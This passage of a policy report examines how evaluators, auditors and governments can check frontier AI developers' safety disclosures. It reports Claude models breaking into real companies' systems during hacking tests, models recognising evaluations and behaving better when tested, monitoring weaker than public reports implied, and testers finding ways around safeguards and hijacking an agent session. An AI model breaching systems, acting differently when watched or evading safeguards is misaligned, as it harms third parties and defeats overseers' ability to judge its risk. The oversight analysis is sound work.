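In a fresh test, the evaluator gives the model tasks that the evaluator has designed. This is the most direct way to check for a false denial. If a developer reports that its model cannot break into a company network and the evaluator watches the model do so, the evaluator can establish that the report is wrong without the developer's files. A failed attempt proves much less, because someone with more time or better tools might have succeeded.

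Evaluators can do some of this work with only the public interface. But commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. To measure that ability, evaluators need a version without safeguards, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes using one as standard for hacking tests. Evaluators should also test the ordinary product, because testing only a version without safeguards can't reveal gaps in the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, and raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

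To repeat a developer's own test, an evaluator needs the same model version, instructions, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. Repeating the test can catch invented results, copying errors and old results reported under a new model's name.

Results also vary by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, a developer that tries ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no successes, in which case it can honestly report that the model failed. An evaluator that then sees one success in ten attempts has not shown that the developer lied. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

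Evaluators can repeat calculations as well as tests. METR (2026) checked the summary of an internal survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative.

A reviewer asks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, which requires access to documents and staff more than access to the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, the company's internal review of it, written answers, and interviews with staff. A reviewer can ask what a vague phrase means, but one who sees only what the developer chose to write down has little chance of finding an omission. Reviewers such as the research group Epoch AI can also examine particular claims using only public evidence.

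| Work | Access needed | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests | Public interface for the product; a version without safeguards for the underlying ability | False denials, weak elicitation by the developer | Results the developer omitted |
| Repeated tests | Exact version, instructions, tools and scoring rules | Invented, miscopied or outdated results | Omitted tests, weak elicitation |
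| Review of evidence | Internal documents, raw data, staff | Vague wording, poor reasoning, and omissions if the reviewer can look beyond the report | Errors in data that the reviewer cannot check |

A developer can discover omissions in its own disclosure while preparing material for an outside reviewer. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It used Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so a government would still have good reason to want an outsider to check a sample.

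### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The August document, Anthropic's second Risk Report, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. They include the claims that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would probably do little harm and that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment it had failed to notice. Anthropic also argued that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent most of the catastrophes a misaligned model might otherwise cause. No single experiment could confirm claims like these, because they are mostly judgements about behaviour that nobody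 has observed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included non-public material, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR changed some wording after the company commented but kept its conclusions.

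Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. Anthropic's case depended heavily on how it had trained its models and on its safeguards, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

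The internal version also made them think less of Anthropic's monitoring, because it included examples, withheld from the public, that suggested the monitoring was weaker than readers of the public report would have thought. There may have been a good reason to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But an official who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true.

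The disagreement over reasons would matter if Anthropic finished a much more capable model next spring. If the July models were safe because the company had aligned them well, the same methods might keep the new one safe. But if they were safe because they were weak, their rating is no guide to the new model. An official who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the agreement might not apply to later models.

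The reviewers ran no new tests for this review, so they had to take the accuracy of the underlying data largely on trust. They also could not know what Anthropic had left out of both the internal and public reports.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR had already distinguished between a conclusion and the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included the survey of staff about their use of the model, in which one answer was miscounted.

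METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluation results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

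Bayes' rule shows why this position is consistent. Suppose a reader starts out 70% confident that a model cannot automate research (the numbers here are invented). If a staff survey would have produced much the same answers whether or not the model could do so, the reader should still be about 70% confident after seeing it. If an outside test then gives a result that is ten times as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has it, the odds rise from 7:3 to 70:3, or about 96%. Nearly all of the added confidence comes from the test. An official who attributed it to the developer's report would place too much trust in the next survey.

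A narrower disagreement followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much deeper access for this review, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data.

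*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic acknowledged publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been correct, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out those omissions.

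### What tests can miss

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. METR ran the model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to it. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model previously evaluated by METR had solved, but it still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR could not establish an upper limit and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

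METR had too few hard tasks, so it had to rely on other evidence. It compared the results with the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of further information that supported the same conclusion. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An official who uses this conclusion to check Anthropic's own account should exclude the information Anthropic supplied, because using it to corroborate that account would be circular reporting. Developers also lack hard tasks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become so easy that they could not distinguish between its strongest models.

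Short deadlines make weak elicitation more likely. Suppose a model completes a difficult break-in once in every 20 attempts. An evaluator with time for three attempts has a 14% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, and may also have better tools. The evaluator's statement that the model failed could be accurate and still badly mislead a power company. A developer that fixes the release date and gives evaluators access only a week beforehand limits what they can find, even if it doesn't intend to.

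METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 was over the model's awareness of evaluation, which METR (2026) argued might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's own August report listed the possibility that such awareness was more common than the company believed.

The size of the resulting error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, the evaluator will see about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20, and will estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The bias usually makes a model look safer than it is, since a model that recognises a test may hide its abilities as well as its misbehaviour.

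Besides making tests look like ordinary work, evaluators with access inside the company can read records of what the model did outside tests. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed show that a model can also mistake reality for a test. An outside partner built all four evaluations and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. Outside evaluators also make mistakes, and these affected companies that had no part in the tests.

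### Who pays, who grants access and who approves publication?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators must hold no shares in the company they evaluate and must not depend on it financially or operationally to be independent. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is far from independent.

Part of Gyges's case is METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to refuse the audit.

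The financial links are less direct. METR accepts no cash from AI developers for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges also traces money to METR from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later financed a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

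Gyges admits in the essay that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, and that nobody can prove the RAND money was always meant for METR. Gyges also accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of lying maliciously when he compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The funding history doesn't support that charge, and METR disclosed the social ties itself.

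METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants. In 2026 it said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk arguments was inadequate, that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating each time. It may have done so because the ratings were right, or because it was friendly to the company and, though willing to criticise details, avoided a conclusion that could delay a product. The record so far isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

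Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than money. Evaluators and developers who trained together and read the same research could overlook the same danger, even if they have no wish to protect each other. Evaluators with ties to a movement that worries about AI catastrophe could instead see more danger than the evidence supports. A government can address both risks by also hiring evaluators from other backgrounds, such as bank security or hospital safety.

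A developer's control over access is harder to remove than payment. Factories in Gujarat corrupted their audits by choosing and paying the auditors. METR refuses cash, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement. Gyges writes that METR's staff know they could lose their access if they do not "play nice".

Evaluators may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their findings. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its findings did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate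 other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers outside the company had to rely on METR's judgement where it was most open to dispute.

In the lighter review published in October, by contrast, METR saw only a report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but left the public less able to check them.

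Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious loss. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so evaluators should spend less effort certifying them and more on producing evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then disagree with an evaluator's interpretation and identify evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. METR tried hard to be transparent in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but even then it published its methods without its prompts or code.

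Cotra's argument is convincing for the scientific questions, on which even METR and Anthropic are unsure. It is less convincing where the evidence would help someone steal a model or evade its monitors. In those cases, a government can ask to read the unredacted version. That would not give the public what Cotra wants, but it would let a second group of experts examine the evaluator's reasoning.

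### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that would show how much confidence an audit deserves. In an audit as they define it, a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They say an audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its secrets and how it makes safety decisions.

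The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 require even less trust, and at level 4 the auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

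Even a good audit today cannot rule out that a determined company has deceived its auditors, so a government checking disclosures also needs sources that the company does not control. A label would still help officials tell reviews apart. METR's October review relied on one internal document and its November assessment on extensive company data, so they deserve different amounts of trust, but a press release could describe either as an independent review.

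To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships. They would also impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standardise contracts so that developers could not shop around for a lenient firm. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The auditors would themselves be audited by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. Some contributors work for organisations, including METR, that would gain from a larger auditing industry, but this does not make the safeguards less sensible.

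Companies can give evaluators deeper access by embedding them. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would do this, and on 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

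Embedded evaluators are especially useful for checking whether a disclosure is complete, because they can look for documents nobody thought to send. They might notice a tenth series of hacking tests in an internal calendar, or hear about it over lunch. But six people cannot follow the work of thousands, and METR had only about 35 employees when Gyges wrote. Evaluators will learn more by choosing which records to sample, without notice, than by reading what their hosts recommend. Access is also of limited use without skill, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of the arrangement, stressing evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

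Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has state power, while an embedded evaluator is there only by invitation. This is right, so officials should not treat the arrangement as a form of regulation. It could still supply evidence to a regulator if the evaluators' contract or the law lets them share their findings without the company's permission. Otherwise, a company that made a false report might be able to stop an evaluator from revealing it.

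An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape its control. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. If one company had refused to take part or demanded heavy redactions, the contrast with the others would have been informative.

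### Illinois's annual audits

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. The law partly answers Gyges, since developers subject to it will no longer be able to avoid outside checks entirely.

How much the audits reveal will depend on matters that voluntary arrangements have left to the companies. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, Illinois may need to assign auditors at random, pay them centrally and repeat checks, as researchers tried in Gujarat. The state will also need to ask for more than a statement that a developer followed its own framework, because an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak one.

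An audit can also become outdated in less than a year. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk within about six months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion if an assumption no longer holds. They also want extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. An auditor who judged a model safe because of its limited abilities, as METR did in October, would have to name the abilities that would change that judgment.

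Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Independence rules strict enough to exclude people with the kind of ties that Gyges criticises would also exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates. The state could ease the shortage by forming teams of specialists in AI, computer security and accounting, drawn from more than one employer, so that no member needed to know everything.

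## What can governments test and inspect for themselves?

A government that cannot find enough outside auditors can employ its own testers. It has to recruit them from the same small group of specialists, usually for lower pay than developers offer, but it can give them knowledge and powers that private evaluators lack.

Governments have knowledge that can help them check developers' claims about dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might report that its model tells amateurs nothing about a pathogen beyond what is in a textbook. This is reassuring only if the textbook omits the steps at which real weapons programmes have failed, and many of the people who know those steps work for governments. American law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret, so a private evaluator without a security clearance might be unable to tell whether a model had described one correctly. Intelligence agencies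 know which software flaws hostile states are exploiting, which helps them judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter outside a test.

Government testers do not need the developer's money, so they can report a critical finding without losing their next contract. They may still lose access if testing is voluntary, as it mostly is in the United States and the United Kingdom. The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, including test results, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access.

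### Testing by agreement in the United States

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, test their models. The unit responsible was the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to major new models both before and after public release. Access after release lets testers check whether the released model still matches the version they saw earlier.

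These tests have found problems that a developer had missed. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's testers found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique to take control of the agent's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Before the tests, OpenAI could have honestly left these flaws out of a report because it didn't know about them.

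On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they too cover testing before and after release, and that developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new administration can change what the testers look for without asking Congress, which is a weakness of testing by agreement.

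No law requires companies to sign these agreements, and Meta was not among the five that had done so by May. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. If CAISI found that a model could do something its developer had told California state officials it could not do, those officials and the public might never find out.

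CAISI can test any model whose weights are publicly available without asking permission. In 2025 it ran models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own servers. But nearly all of the strongest models are closed, and their developers decide which version the government sees. Testers should therefore ask for a digital fingerprint of the model they receive and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale.

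### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Unlike the Biden order that Trump had rescinded, it does not require companies to report anything. Most of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but section 3 sets up a way for agencies to test new models before release.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job mainly to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. Within 60 days they had to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed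 it, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. CAISI does not appear in the order, although the agencies must consult NIST.

The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public does so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

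| Step | Does the order require it? |
|---|---|
| Agencies build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Yes |
| The developer asks whether its model is covered | No |
| The developer gives the government early access | No |
| Agencies tell the developer the result | Only "as appropriate" |
| The developer waits for approval before release | No, and the section does not authorise any licensing requirement |

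The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave testers only two days of access would still be within the framework. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, and that the White House postponed the signing after companies worried about overregulation. The shorter period matters more for tests that staff have to design around an unfamiliar ability than for tests that computers can run overnight.

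The framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise the administration's current approach. A developer that expects the government to intervene has good reason to cooperate early. But officials cannot count on early cooperation when they most need it, because a company with something to hide has the most to lose by giving them access.

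Unlike the computing thresholds in state law, a definition based on capabilities can include a model that became dangerous without an enormous training run. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The access period is also tied to a planned release. A developer that intended to keep a model for its own research could ask for a ruling on it, but the framework sets no date by which the government would see the model.

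The order also does not tell the agencies to compare their results with what the developer has reported elsewhere. The NSA might find that a model can break into a well-defended network in the same month that California receives a summary that rates the risk as low, and neither would know of the conflict.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The NSA helps write the benchmark and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority without any outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise can catch the agency's errors. If the benchmark contains a faulty task that no model can complete, every model will look weaker than it is, and no outsider will be able to point out the fault because the task is secret.

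The NSA also has its own interests. Its work includes breaking into foreign networks, and a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that hopes to use a model might prefer to keep quiet about what the model can do, or might be reluctant to delay its arrival. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but there probably wouldn't be, because the process is classified.

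Secrecy also has advantages. A useful hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Publishing the threshold would show foreign governments which abilities worry the United States. Developers could also train a model to fail the specific tasks in a published test, which would make the model look safer without removing the underlying ability. Even when nobody intends to cheat, published tasks tend to end up in training data and make later results hard to interpret.

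These reasons justify hiding the tasks from the public, but not from every outside expert. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

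This would be a clear improvement, but the suggested centres work for the department that contains the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. The government could include an assessor with a different sponsor, such as one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It could also publish the benchmark's rules while keeping the tasks secret. Developers and other governments would then at least know how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use and roughly how skilled a human attacker it has to match.

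More openness from the government would help developers correct their reports. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models, that the order sets no deadlines for a reply, and that developers will have limited ability to challenge a designation. A company whose tests missed a dangerous ability needs to know which kind of task exposed it. If the NSA says only that the model is covered, the company may repeat the mistake in its next disclosure.

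Classified results are also awkward to use against a company that disputes them, because a regulator can't easily show a judge or the public a test it is not allowed to describe. The regulator can instead treat the classified result as a lead and look for the same ability with an unclassified test. If that test also detects the ability, the regulator has evidence it can use openly.

### The UK AI Security Institute

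Britain tests models through a specialised body outside its intelligence services. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems. Like CAISI, it relies on companies' cooperation, because no British law requires developers to hand over their models.

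The Institute's staff ask models expert questions, give them software tools and long tasks to complete, and study whether people with little training do better in a laboratory with a model's help. They also attack the safeguards meant to make models refuse dangerous requests. On hacking tasks suitable for an apprentice, the best models' success rate rose from roughly one in ten in early 2024 to about half in 2025. That year, the Institute tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. The newest models are well beyond that level.

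The testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the effort required varied widely. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general method for extracting dangerous biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A developer could correctly write "our safeguards can be bypassed" about either model, but an official who read only that sentence would not know that the second took about 40 times as long to break. Government testers can supply this measurement even when they agree with the developer's conclusion.

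The *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly describes progress across the field, so outsiders can't use it to check what a particular company has said about a particular model. The Institute's staff can make that check if they keep the detailed results. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they don't expect to be ranked publicly, but the public then has to rely on officials to notice discrepancies and act on them.

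Testers also learn about incidents by being present when they happen. In 2026, UK government testers reported an incident that was not among the four break-ins Anthropic disclosed, so an official who relied on the company's list would have missed it. A government that runs its own tests has its own record of them, and a developer can't leave incidents out of that record.

### Resident inspectors

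A government can't learn by testing a model from outside which other tests the developer ran, or what the developer does with models it never hands over. It could learn more by stationing inspectors inside the company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and normally keeps at least two at each site. The plant must give them office space and the same unrestricted access as regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Fees from the industry pay for much of the Commission's budget, but a plant does not choose its inspectors or set their salaries.

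Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, a resident inspector would be there by right and would report to the government without asking the company first.

Suppose a developer reports on 388 test runs of a new model. An inspector who traces some of them back to the original records can tell whether the report is correct, but not whether it is complete, because the developer chose which runs to include.

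To look for omissions, the inspector has to start from the log of jobs run on the company's computers and check whether they appear in the report. Suppose the log lists 400 test runs and the report leaves out 12 of them. If the inspector draws 60 runs at random from the log and looks for each in the report, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 86%. Tracing 60 runs from the report back to the log would find no omissions, because the missing runs are not in the report.

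If both documents are in a suitable format, software can compare all 400 entries in seconds. Deciding what counts as a test run is harder. A company that wanted to hide one could label it as ordinary engineering work, so the inspector should also sample jobs with other labels and ask the people who started them what they were for. If a run is missing, the inspector can often find out why the same afternoon, while an official who has only the report might exchange letters with the company for a month.

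Inspectors could also repeat a few tests on the original model to see whether they get similar results. They should include some tests that the developer regards as unimportant, since a company preparing for inspection will take most care over the results it expects the government to check. For models used only inside the company, inspectors could compare the stated limits on a model's use with the log of what it did.

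This access would create a security risk, because an inspector who could copy a model's weights would be one more person a foreign intelligence service might bribe or deceive. Inspectors would rarely need to take anything away, since most of their work requires only reading logs and watching tests on the company's own machines. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, which could bring sensitive details of many companies' models together in federal computer systems and make those systems a target.

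Capture is a slower danger, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Inspectors depend on a company's staff for explanations, eat lunch with them and may hope to work there later for several times the salary. To limit this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at a site. Seven years would be far too long at an AI developer, which may replace its models and half its staff within two years. Moving inspectors between companies every year or so would reduce the risk and let them compare how developers keep records, but the government would lose some knowledge of how a particular company works with each move.

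Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss a false report. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining. The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the damage developed. Its operator later admitted that employees had knowingly given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission false information about earlier examinations of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

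The Commission could also have acted sooner. In late 2001 its staff prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection, but they let it run until February. The Commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. That pressure affected officials at headquarters, and a rule about moving resident inspectors would not have applied to them. For AI, a second team outside the company could repeat a random sample of the resident inspectors' checks, much as engineering colleges did with the auditors' checks in Gujarat. The office could also publish how often it overrules its own inspectors.

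### What Congress has proposed

The Trump administration has so far preferred auditors hired by the companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could provide a useful second account, but a "morally binding" commitment gives the government no way to demand their findings.

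According to Hashim and colleagues, three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and when the government can step in.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
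|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one |
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
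| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act had bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill with independent audits, incident reports, duties that varied with the developer's size, and uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision would therefore produce more evidence about whether a developer's report is accurate than about whether the model is safe enough.

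The MONITOR Act would give the government the most leverage in a dispute with a developer, because a company that needs approval has to answer questions before it can sell anything. Regulators used the same leverage to make Volkswagen tell the truth. Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The independence of the private verifiers in Schiff's bill and Trahan's will depend on who chooses and pays them.

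The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the nuclear model. Its evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would see the systems governments now know least about. The regulator could also limit how fast developers' models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. To enforce the growth limits, it would have to measure growth without relying on the company's own figures, which is another reason to have evaluators on site. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

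At least one developer has asked for a stronger CAISI. In June, OpenAI proposed making it the government's main institution for frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In return, OpenAI wanted federal law to adopt the main state rules and then prevent states from adding their own. None of the three current proposals would do this.

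None of the proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help, but a bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

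Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If it passed in March 2027, the government's evaluators might not start work until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model, but until the evaluators started, the evidence for such an order would have to come from voluntary tests, employees or people outside the company who had noticed something wrong.

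## What evidence do suppliers, affected companies and public records hold?

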